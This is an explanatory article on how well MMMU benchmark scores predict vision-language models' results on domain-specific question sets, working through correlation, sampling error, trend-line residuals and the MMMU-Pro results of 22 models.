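# Do MMMU scores predict how vision-language models do on new, domain-specific questions?

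## What MMMU tests, and what it means for one test to predict another

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) is an exam for vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Its questions are college-level and include pictures. Since its release in November 2023, it has become one of the standard tests for comparing these models.

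People who need a model for one particular job, such as reading X-rays or answering questions about Korean history, seldom find published scores for exactly that job, so they often use MMMU scores instead. This works only if models that do well on MMMU also do well on other visual questions. MMMU is a general benchmark (a test averaged over many subjects), while the X-ray questions are a domain set (questions from one field, country or kind of task). Whether MMMU predicts scores on a domain set depends on the models, the questions and what "predict" means, since people use the word in several ways.

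### The exam

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) chose the subjects for *MMMU* from common university majors, keeping those in which pictures are a normal part of the work. They excluded law and linguistics for lack of suitable problems. This left 30 subjects in six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. More than 50 students gathered about 13,000 questions from college exams, quizzes, textbooks and online material, and wrote some of their own. The organisers told the students to prefer questions whose answers appear separately, such as at the back of the book, to make it less likely that models had already seen the answers. After the organisers removed duplicates and roughly the easiest tenth, 11,550 questions remained, 94% of them multiple choice.

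MMMU's questions are divided into 150 examples, 900 validation questions (30 per subject) and 10,500 test questions. For many well-known models, including GPT-4o, the results table has a validation score but no test score, so their reported results rest on just those 900 questions.

Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a results page from a company that evaluates models, includes a sample question that shows the model an image and asks for the best explanation of the overall trend in it. The options are migration into Central Asia, the spread of disease along the Silk Road, invasions by the Mongols, and famine after failed harvests. To answer properly, a model must read the trend from the image, know some history, and work out which cause would produce that trend. Yue and colleagues meant the exam to test perception, knowledge and reasoning, so a single MMMU score combines all three. When they examined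 150 mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested in full, they attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to bad reasoning.

MMMU also mixes 30 types of images, from chemical structures to sheet music, but in uneven numbers. The exam's website, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, lists 3,184 diagrams and 2,267 tables, but only 198 MRI, CT and X-ray images and 170 maps.

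To measure human performance, the team recruited 90 college seniors, three for each subject, to answer the 30 validation questions in their own field. They could consult their textbooks but not search the internet. The weakest seniors scored 76.2%, the middle ones 82.6% and the best 88.6%.

### Where scores stand at the end of 2026

MMMU looked very hard in 2023, when GPT-4V got 55.7% of the test set right and the best open models got about 34%. GPT-4o reached 69.1% on the validation set in 2024, and models now have little room left to improve. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) filtered 18 visual benchmarks, removing the questions that models could answer without the picture, then those that nearly every current model gets right, then those with faulty answer keys or wording. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions remained.

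Testers have largely moved to *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a harder successor that drops questions text-only models could answer and adds more answer options. It is now nearly saturated as well. In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon led the *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* table from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 89% each, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 88%. Vals AI has archived its own version and no longer runs new models on it because it considers the test saturated. In its last table, from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.64%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 89.88% and Claude Fable 5 with 89.31%.

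These two sets of figures should not be ranked together, because Vals AI gives the model four answer choices per question and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies ten. Blind guessing therefore scores 25% on the first and 10% on the second. Vals AI also says that the leading models have slightly passed the best human experts, but the comparison is loose because those experts were students who answered the original MMMU questions and were not tested on MMMU-Pro.

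Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models can't be statistically told apart and their scores are close to the highest level any model has reached. A benchmark on which models outscore people is therefore not necessarily saturated, and it can still be useful if the models differ from each other by more than the noise. By this definition, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied showed saturation.

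### Four meanings of "tracks"

Suppose a hospital has its own set of chest X-ray questions, has not yet run any models on them, and knows only the models' MMMU scores. When someone tells the hospital that MMMU "tracks" performance on X-rays, the claim could be any of these:

- Models with higher MMMU scores tend to have higher X-ray scores.
- From a model's MMMU score one can work out roughly what percentage it will get on the X-rays.
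- If model A beats model B on MMMU, A also beats B on the X-rays.
- The best model on MMMU is the best model on the X-rays.

A hospital that wants to buy one model cares mostly about the last. If it needs at least 80% accuracy before it will use any model at all, it cares about the percentage. The claims can come apart. Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models on their full pool of questions and on the filtered remainder, and the order barely moved, while the average score fell by 20.3 points. Anyone who carried the old percentages over to the new set would have had the order about right and every level far too high. (The overlap flatters the agreement in order here, because the filtered questions were part of the pool to begin with.)

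None of the four claims establishes whether either test measures the ability it is named for (psychologists call this construct validity), because two tests can agree closely while sharing the same flaw.

Researchers often compare two tests using the same models' scores on both. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) calls this benchmark agreement testing when it is used to validate a new benchmark against established ones. The comparison relies on a few statistics, each suited to a different one of the four claims.

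### The statistics, on five invented models

Take five imaginary models with these percentages:

| Model | General benchmark | Domain set | Trend-line prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 20.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 45 | 31 | 30.3 | +0.7 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 40.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 78 | 54 | 51.9 | +2.1 |
| E | 80 | 51 | 53.2 | −2.2 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For each model, take the distance of its general score from the average general score, and multiply it by the distance of its domain score from the average domain score. Add up the products, then divide by a term that puts the result between −1 and 1:

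r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here that is 1,201 / √(1,839 × 795), or 0.99, which is almost as high as a correlation can go.

The trend line is the straight line that best fits the five points, and a residual is the model's actual domain score minus the score on the line. R² is the share of the variation in domain scores that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the domain scores from their average add up to 795, and the squared residuals add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 10/795, again 0.99. With one predictor and a straight line, R² equals r squared. R² is relevant to the claim about levels, but the residuals are more useful to a practical reader because they are in percentage points. In this example, no domain score is more than 2.2 points from the line.

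Rank correlation compares only the two orderings, not the size of the gaps between scores. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores, and here it is 0.9. Kendall's τ is the number of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, of which nine agree and one does not, so τ is 0.8. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the share of wrongly ordered pairs as (1 − τ)/2, which is 10% here.

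The only pair that the general benchmark ranks in the wrong order is D and E, the two best models. It puts E first, but D scores higher on the domain set, so a buyer who relied on the 0.99 correlation and chose E would get the wrong model.

Pearson's r is so high because A trails E by 50 points on one test and 31 on the other, and those gaps outweigh a 3-point reversal at the top. Without A, B and C, the correlation is −1. A correlation across many models of very different ability can therefore be a poor guide to the order of a few close ones, and published correlations are mostly of the first kind. Thresholds for "good" agreement don't help much either. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) uses τ above 0.8 as a rough mark of high agreement, with the warning that one overall correlation is often not enough. A τ of 0.8 among ten models still leaves four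 or five pairs in the wrong order, and it does not show which pairs those are.

Real data show the same pattern. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a study of how well language models forecast the effects of changes at a company, ranks 12 models once on a benchmark and once on real corporate changes. The two rankings correlate at ρ = 0.92, and the same five models lead both. Yet Anthropic's Sonnet is second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes score between −1.18 and −0.98, so tiny differences change their order. A test of whether the 12 models' scores on the real changes differ at all gave p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The data could support a broad ordering without supporting the claim that any particular model was second.

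### Sampling error

Part of that reshuffling is luck in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger set that the testers could have used. A different draw would have given the same model a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, the typical size of that wobble, the standard error, is

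√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. About 95% of the time the score that the model would get on the larger set lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one.

For a model that scores 69% on MMMU's 900 validation questions, the standard error is 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 66 to 72%. Domain sets are usually smaller, so their scores are noisier. A score of 27% on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval of 22 to 32%. If those questions have four options each, that score is indistinguishable from guessing. This noise also limits how well anything can predict scores on a small domain set. Even if MMMU and the 300 questions measured exactly the same ability, the domain scores would scatter around the trend line by two or three points because of sampling error.

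To compare two models, one needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. With only the two published percentages, one can calculate it as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Artificial Analysis asks 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions once each, so a score of 89% has a standard error of about 0.75 points, a score of 88% about 0.78, and the difference between them about 1.1. A difference would have to exceed roughly 2.1 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The leaders score 89, 89 and 88, and rounding could hide a gap of almost 2 points at most, so one cannot rank these three models from these figures.

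The scores in Vals AI's table are just as close together. Vals AI reports a standard deviation of about 1 point for its scores, so two scores must differ by about 2.8 points to count as different. The top twelve models, which come from five companies, are within 2.6 points of each other.

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores. The models tend to miss the same hard questions, and pairing their answers cancels out that shared variation. Miller recommends doing this whenever possible. For a coding test of 164 questions on which models score around 50%, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. For the MMMU-Pro leaders, pairing would lower the threshold from 2.1 points to about 1.5, assuming a correlation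 of 0.5 between two models' answers, so a 1-point gap would still be too small to detect. Pairing also requires each model's answers to the individual questions, and leaderboards usually show only totals.

The same check applies to the invented models. D beat E by 54 to 51 on the domain set. If that set had 300 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and the swap in ranking might disappear with another 300 questions. When two models score this close together, whether they swap places or keep the same order is weak evidence about whether the tests agree.

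The formula accounts only for sampling error, and scores can be wrong for other reasons. Qwen 3.5 Plus ranks last in Vals AI's results with 22.77%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the same developer, scores 81.91%. This looks like a fault in running or marking the test, which an error bar would not reveal.

### What a single average hides

Even on a large sample, two models can reach the same average in different ways. In MMMU's early results from 2023, InstructBLIP-T5-XXL, a small open vision-language model, and GPT-4, run as a text-only model without the pictures, both scored 33.8% on the test set. The table shows that pair next to two vision-language models from 2024 that were also level with each other. All four models are now outdated, and their scores serve here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

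| Discipline (number of test questions) | InstructBLIP-T5-XXL | GPT-4, no images | VILA1.5 | Qwen-VL-MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design (1,163) | 48.5 | 32.9 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
| Business (1,428) | 30.6 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| Science (2,426) | 27.6 | 30.6 | 37.7 | 36.3 |
| Health and medicine (1,752) | 33.6 | 41.3 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Humanities and social science (947) | 49.8 | 53.0 | 74.0 | 70.4 |
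| Technology and engineering (2,784) | 29.4 | 28.4 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Overall (10,500) | 33.8 | 33.8 | 46.9 | 46.8 |

InstructBLIP leads by 15.6 points in art and design, where seeing the image helps, while GPT-4 leads by 7.7 points in health and medicine, where knowledge learned from text helps. Both gaps are several times larger than sampling error would explain. Someone with a set of medical questions and someone with a set of art questions should therefore have picked different models, but they couldn't have known this from the overall scores.

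VILA1.5 and Qwen-VL-MAX have equal averages and also score similarly in each discipline, which is probably common. Their largest gap is 3.6 points, in the humanities, and that is within sampling error for 947 questions. Their equal averages therefore reflect similar abilities, at least at the level of whole disciplines. Equal averages are misleading when models have different strengths, and a model that cannot see at all is an extreme example.

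Recent models can also rank differently on different kinds of question. In June 2026 results from Yuan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same average over seven kinds of visual question, 47.2% and 47.3%. Claude leads by 54.9% to 41.7% on expert knowledge. Qwen leads by 67.8% to 58.2% on spatial understanding, which includes counting objects and judging where they are. The expert-knowledge questions all come from MMMU and MMMU-Pro. A buyer who used those scores to choose a model for a spatial task would have picked Claude, which is almost 10 points weaker on spatial understanding.

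## Fitting and reading a trend line, from MMMU to MMMU-Pro

Plotting models' scores on one test against their scores on another comes from research on image classifiers, models that name the main object in a photo. The standard test for these models was ImageNet. By 2019 developers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years, and many people suspected that the scores had become inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building the test a second time. They took 10,000 new photos from Flickr, the original source, and had crowd workers select them under the original instructions. They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller test with ten categories, using 2,000 new tiny images.

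Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Sampling error was only about 1 point. Yet the scores lay almost exactly on straight lines:

new ImageNet score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

new CIFAR-10 score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

The latest models lost the least, though they came after the most tuning and should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the old scores. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell by 2.9 points and the oldest method by 12.5. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were a little harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate photos. The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, from 2012, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but only 0.4 points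 had separated them on the old test.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the line into a measuring instrument. They wanted to know which training methods make a model robust, meaning that it holds up on unfamiliar images. A higher score on the unfamiliar images does not settle this, because a model that is better at everything will also be better there. So they defined effective robustness as

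ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is model f's score on the standard test, acc₂ its score on the new one, and β(acc₁) the score that the trend line predicts. This is the residual under another name. They fitted the line only to 78 ordinary models, so that the models with special training could not pull it towards themselves.

Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, most methods meant to add robustness left models on the trend line. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data. They scored only 1 or 2 points above the line, and another model, trained on 300 million images, scored no higher than the line predicted.

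*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and to satellite photos, wildlife camera images and other material. (This is not the Miller who wrote about error bars.) R² was above 0.97 for most of the pairs of tests the paper highlighted. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the trend line but not off it.

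### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found failures, including a medical one. They trained models to spot tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. On the wildlife photos, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed one line (R² 0.88), and models trained from scratch followed another, much looser one (R² 0.54).

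The relationship can even be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real cases where models with higher scores on the familiar test did worse on the unfamiliar one. In those cases, anyone who shortlists models by the familiar test will discard the ones that do best on the unfamiliar test.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed one way that one score can fall as the other rises. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour loosely matched the answer, gave some training images wrong labels, and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. To memorise the errors, a network relies on irrelevant features such as colour, so it does worse when the colours change. The two scores rose together when few labels were wrong, but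 one fell as the other rose when many were. They also trained more than 400 models on satellite photos, some with wrong labels and some without. One score again fell as the other rose among models that had memorised all the wrong labels, while the two rose together among models with clean labels and those that had not memorised every error. In their simplest setting, more data made things worse because it also added more wrong labels to memorise.

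A trend line can also fit a full test set well but fail on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets and found coherent groups of images on which the trend broke down, although the full sets showed a strong positive correlation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the problem to the choice of test sets, many of which leave the shortcuts that models rely on unchanged, so relying on them doesn't lower accuracy.

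The most important caveat for MMMU is that vision-language models from different companies have learned from different and largely undisclosed data, whereas the ImageNet studies mostly compared models trained on the same images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photos. Which group looked more robust depended on whether the horizontal axis showed an ImageNet test or a YFCC test, so the paper proposes using both tests as predictors in the regression. A model's residual from the MMMU trend line could also change sign if a different general benchmark replaced MMMU.

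### How MMMU became MMMU-Pro

MMMU-Pro is a good place to practise reading a trend line, because its makers changed the original exam in three known steps.

First, Yue and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without seeing the picture. Four text-only models tried each question ten times, and the team removed a question if at least three of the models each got it right more than five times. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject.

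MMMU-Pro next raised the number of answer options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the additional wrong answers, Claude 3.5 screened them, and human reviewers checked the results in two rounds. They dropped 70 questions whose link to the picture was unclear, leaving 1,730. Not every question reached ten options, so random guessing scores 12.8% rather than 10%.

For the last step, annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a screenshot or photo of it, varying the fonts and backgrounds. In this version the model receives only an image, so it has to find and read the question and options before answering. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option score and the screenshot score.

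In published results for 22 models from 2024, the average score was 53.1% on MMMU's validation set, 47.8% on the filtered questions with the original options, 35.8% with ten options and 27.3% on screenshots. Adding options lowered scores the most, largely because random guesses succeed less often. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, an average of 47.8% with four options means that it knows about 30% of the answers, and it should score about 37% with ten options. Lost guesses therefore account for roughly 10 of the 12 points. The rest presumably comes from more tempting wrong answers, or from elimination becoming harder.

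### Two lines through 22 models

The two trend lines below are a fresh calculation from the table that Yue and colleagues published, not a result of theirs. The horizontal axis is always the MMMU validation score. The slope and intercept come from

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

intercept = ȳ − slope × x̄

For the ten-option scores, the slope is 1,988 / 1,908, or 1.04, and the intercept is −19.5. For the screenshots, the slope is 2,223 / 1,908, or 1.17, and the intercept is −34.6.

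| Model | MMMU | Ten options | Residual | Screenshot | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 54.0 | +1.5 | 49.7 | +3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 55.0 | +3.3 | 48.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August) | 65.8 | 49.4 | +0.3 | 44.4 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 49.2 | +1.5 | 43.3 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May) | 62.2 | 46.5 | +1.2 | 40.5 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.4 | 39.9 | −2.5 | 35.2 | +0.5 |
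| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 58.3 | 41.9 | +0.7 | 38.0 | +4.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 38.0 | −1.7 | 24.0 | −7.6 |
| InternVL2-40B | 55.2 | 36.3 | −1.7 | 32.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 54.1 | 34.1 | −2.8 | 27.0 | −1.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 52.5 | 33.4 | −1.8 | 25.0 | −1.6 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 35.9 | +1.3 | 14.1 | −11.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 51.2 | 32.5 | −1.3 | 25.4 | +0.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 49.9 | 31.0 | −1.5 | 19.2 | −4.4 |
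| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 49.8 | 30.2 | −2.2 | 24.2 | +0.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.8 | 29.5 | −1.8 | 18.7 | −3.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 48.1 | 30.3 | −0.3 | 17.2 | −4.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 46.6 | 30.1 | +1.1 | 15.6 | −4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 43.0 | 26.3 | +1.0 | 13.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41.1 | 25.3 | +2.0 | 17.2 | +3.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 36.2 | 19.8 | +1.6 | 14.5 | +6.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3 | 19.4 | +2.1 | 14.6 | +8.0 |

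R² is 0.97 for the ten-option scores and 0.85 for the screenshots. The difference is clearer in the typical size of a residual, which is 1.8 points for the ten-option scores and 4.9 for the screenshots. To calculate this size, we divide the sum of the squared residuals by n − 2 and take the square root. We subtract 2 because the line's slope and intercept are both estimated from the data.

The 0.97 overstates how well MMMU predicts scores on new questions, because the two tests overlap. Of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 577 come from the same MMMU validation set used for the horizontal axis. If a model got lucky on those questions, some of that luck also raises its MMMU-Pro score. MMMU-Pro is about the easiest benchmark to predict from MMMU, so MMMU is unlikely to predict scores on X-rays or Korean history questions any better.

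### What the slope and the intercept mean

A slope of 1.04 means that two models 10 points apart on MMMU tend to be about 10.4 points apart on the ten-option questions. The slope describes differences between models, so raising one model's MMMU score by 10 points will not necessarily raise its score on the ten-option questions by 10.4. If the gain came from training on MMMU-style questions, it might not carry over at all.

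We also can't conclude much from the slope being above 1. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.95 to 1.13, and for the screenshots it is 0.93 to 1.40. Both intervals include 1, and with a slope of exactly 1, every model would lose the same number of points. Recht and colleagues could draw conclusions from their slope of 1.11 because its interval, 1.07 to 1.19, excluded 1.

The intercept of −19.5 is the score the line predicts for a model with 0% on MMMU. No such model exists, since random guessing gets 22.1%. At 22.1%, the line predicts 3.5% on ten options, while guessing gets 12.8%. The intercept only fixes the height of the line, which is more useful to state at the centre of the data, where a model with 53% on MMMU scores about 36% with ten options and 27% on screenshots.

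### Reading the models that fall off

VILA-1.5-40B departs most clearly from the trend. It scores 1.3 points above the line on the ten-option questions, but 11.8 points below it when the same questions are shown as screenshots. Its 14.1% on the screenshots is barely better than the 12.4% expected from random guessing. Both versions cover the same subject matter, so something about the input format, rather than a lack of knowledge, explains the fall.

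It is less certain whether VILA was unable to read the questions in the screenshots or read them and answered badly. Yue and colleagues measured how well 13 of the models could copy out the text in the screenshots, but VILA was not among them. They also report that VILA did worse when they asked it to reason step by step, and suspect that it has trouble following instructions and giving its answer in the required form.

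The official score is the average of the two results, so it hides this difference. VILA averages 25.0% and LLaVA-NeXT-72B averages 25.1%, but VILA is decent at ordinary questions and very poor with screenshots, while LLaVA-NeXT-72B is mediocre at both.

LLaVA-OneVision-72B, 7.6 points below the screenshot line, is a weaker case. Its shortfall is more than three times what sampling error in the two scores would produce, but only 1.6 times the typical residual, and one or two residuals of that size are unremarkable among 22 models. In the copying test, the model reproduced 87.8% of the text correctly, about as well as InternVL2-Llama3-76B (88.1%) and GPT-4o mini (89.6%). Those models scored 38.0% and 35.2% on the screenshots, while LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 24.0%, so it could read the questions but failed to use what it read. The prompt may account for some of the deficit, since on art and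 design screenshots the model scored 37.5% when it answered directly and 20.4% when it had to reason first.

One can also correlate the residuals of the two lines. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses this method for language models, removing the part of each score that a common reference test predicts and correlating what is left. For the 22 models here, the raw ten-option and screenshot scores correlate at 0.93. After removing what MMMU predicts, the correlation is 0.37, which is not clearly different from zero with so few models. Nearly all of the agreement between the two formats was therefore about which models are generally strong. Whether a model does better than MMMU predicts on typed questions is a poor guide to whether it will do so on screenshots of the same questions.

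### When the models are close together

Nine of the 22 models score between 46 and 55% on MMMU. For these nine alone, R² drops from 0.85 to 0.39 for the screenshots and from 0.97 to 0.67 for the ten-option questions.

This is range restriction. If the slope b and the typical residual s stay the same, then

R² = b²σ² / (b²σ² + s²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the MMMU scores. Across all 22 models σ is 9.5 points, and among the nine it is 2.3. The residuals have not shrunk, but there is far less difference between the models left to explain. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.64 for the ten-option questions and 0.24 for the screenshots, in the neighbourhood of what the nine models show.

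With so few models, a single outlier can greatly change R². Removing VILA from the nine raises R² for the screenshots from 0.39 to 0.84, because the other eight happen to line up well. So the 0.39 isn't evidence that MMMU generally fails to order mid-range models on screenshots, but a buyer choosing among nine similar models can't know beforehand whether one of them is an outlier like VILA.

The same thing happens in other fields. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) finds that when software predicts how people will rate the quality of speech and video, its correlations with the human ratings shift considerably within a narrow band of quality.

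The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) finds only positive correlations among six text benchmarks across 4,576 language models, but in a subset of 188 models, a mathematics test (MATH) and a test of multi-step reasoning (MuSR) correlate at −0.64. This is mostly due to the mix of model sizes. Large models beat small ones on both tests, which makes the correlation more positive. When the models in a sample vary less in size, other differences between them affect the correlation more.

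Unrelated tests can correlate almost perfectly when only a handful of models are compared. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts scores on 133 benchmarks from one another, warns about a regression fitted to five leading models. The strongest model overall tends to score highest on both tests, whatever they measure.

Yue and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers. One version scored 0.8 points higher on MMMU, and the other scored 0.7 points higher on the screenshots. The researchers take this as a hint about which kind of encoder suits the screenshot format. But both gaps are smaller than the standard error of a difference, which is about 2.3 points for the 900 MMMU questions and 1.3 points for the 1,730 screenshot questions, treating the two versions' scores as independent. The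 reversal may therefore be due to chance.

### Floors, ceilings and the logit scale

The largest positive residuals on the screenshots belong to the two weakest models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B (8.0 points above the line) and LLaVA-NeXT-13B (6.9 above). Both read screenshots poorly, copying out only 37% and 51% of the text correctly. They scored 14.6% and 14.5% on the questions, while the line predicts 6.6% and 7.6%, which is worse than guessing. Scores stop falling once a model does no better than guessing, so the true relationship flattens out there while the straight line continues down.

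The floor also affects the rest of the line, because the two models raise its left end and make it less steep. Residuals near the floor therefore need to be interpreted differently, and models that score no better than guessing are best left out of the fit.

The highest score the straight line can predict on the ten-option questions is 84.7%, for a model with 100% on MMMU. But the leaders in Artificial Analysis' table have 89% on MMMU-Pro, which would require 104% on MMMU according to the line.

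The standard fix is to stretch the scale near its ends. The logit of a score p is

ln( p / (1 − p) )

On this scale, going from 50 to 60% is a step of 0.41, and going from 89 to 99% is a step of 2.5. This fits the intuition that eliminating most of the last errors is a bigger achievement than getting a few more answers right in the middle of the range. Taori and colleagues used the logit. Miller and colleagues used the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution, and found the lines substantially straighter than on the raw percentages. They also gave a reason why a line might appear. In their simple model, the data points form two classes, each a round cloud, and the new test moves the clouds closer together by a factor α and widens them by a factor γ. For any classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, the probit of the new score is then close to α/γ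 times the probit of the old one. The result assumes that the rest of the shift is in a random direction unrelated to the classifier.

Refitting the ten-option scores on the logit scale raises R² only from 0.97 to 0.98, and the two fits are almost indistinguishable within the range of the data. Outside that range they differ widely. For a model with 90% on MMMU, the straight line predicts 74% on ten options and the logit line predicts 85%. On the logit line, 89% on the ten-option questions corresponds to 92% on MMMU, which is at least a possible score.

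The logit does not correct for guessing, because its lower limit is 0%, while guessing alone gives a score of 12%. One can adjust for guessing first by replacing p with (p − g)/(1 − g), where g is the guessing rate. But models near the guessing rate then get scores close to zero or below it, and the logit greatly magnifies the noise in those scores.

A better scale also doesn't make old models a reliable guide to new ones. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) re-examined a well-known trend in which stronger language models represent the world more like vision models do. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' values on reasoning benchmarks less accurately than the newer models' own average did. All 22 models in the MMMU-Pro table date from 2024, and today's models score well beyond their range.

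### Noise on the horizontal axis

Ordinary regression treats the horizontal scores as exact. They aren't. If they contain random error, the fitted slope shrinks towards zero:

fitted slope = true slope × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the models. Among the 22 models, the variance of the MMMU scores is 91, of which sampling error contributes about 2.8, so reliability is 0.97 and sampling error has little effect. Among the nine mid-range models, the variance is only 5.5, so the same calculation gives a reliability of about 0.5, and half of the variation in their MMMU scores could be sampling error.

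Noise also limits how high a correlation can get. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the maximum as the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, provided that their errors are independent. A predictor with a reliability of 0.5 could then correlate at most 0.71 with a perfectly reliable domain set, for an R² of 0.5. Yet the nine models reach an R² of 0.67 on the ten-option questions, because the errors are not independent here. The tests share hundreds of questions, and an unusually hard batch lowers all the models' scores together without changing their order.

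The evaluator's set-up can change a score by much more than sampling error does. Vals AI lists GPT-4o mini at 56.6% on a test it calls MMMU Pro, while Yue and colleagues report 39.9% with ten answer options and 35.2% on screenshots. Vals AI uses four options, and Yue and colleagues got a similar score, 55.3%, with four. Reading the 56.6% as a ten-option score would overstate the model's result by about 17 points.

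Prompting also affects scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% on the ten-option questions when it answered directly and 55.0% when it reasoned first. With the lower score, its residual would be −9.0 instead of +3.3, and it would be the farthest model from the trend line by a wide margin. Vals AI found a similar gap for Grok 4 Fast, which scored 72.8% with reasoning on and 63.4% with it off.

Some entries look wrong. Vals AI, for example, lists Grok 4.3 at 83.1% and its successor, Grok 4.5, at 61.8%. If a model's score on the horizontal axis is wrong, the model will look off-trend in the same direction on every domain set. Before attributing a residual to a model's abilities, it is worth checking that both scores come from the same version of the model with the same reasoning setting, and that a second evaluator gets similar scores.

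### Models of one family are not independent points

The 22 models come from only 11 families. Six are LLaVA models, three are InternVL2, three are Qwen2-VL, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o appear twice each. Models in the same family share training data and design, so they tend to fall on the same side of the line. All three InternVL2 models are above the screenshot line. Four of the six LLaVA models are below it, and the other two are the ones at the guessing floor. The usual formulas treat the models as 22 independent data points, which makes the line look better established than it is.

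Linguists have long had this problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether languages that put affixes after the stem also put adpositions after the noun. It splits the correlation into a part between families, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.86, and a part within families, with an interval of −0.67 to 0.98. The pooled data therefore contained good evidence about the correlation between families but almost none about the correlation within them.

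One line might nevertheless fit all models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) proposes that model families share a small set of underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those capabilities. Every family would then fall on the same line, though at different points along it. The ten-option results fit this proposal well, but the screenshot results fit it badly, at least if MMMU is the only measure of capability.

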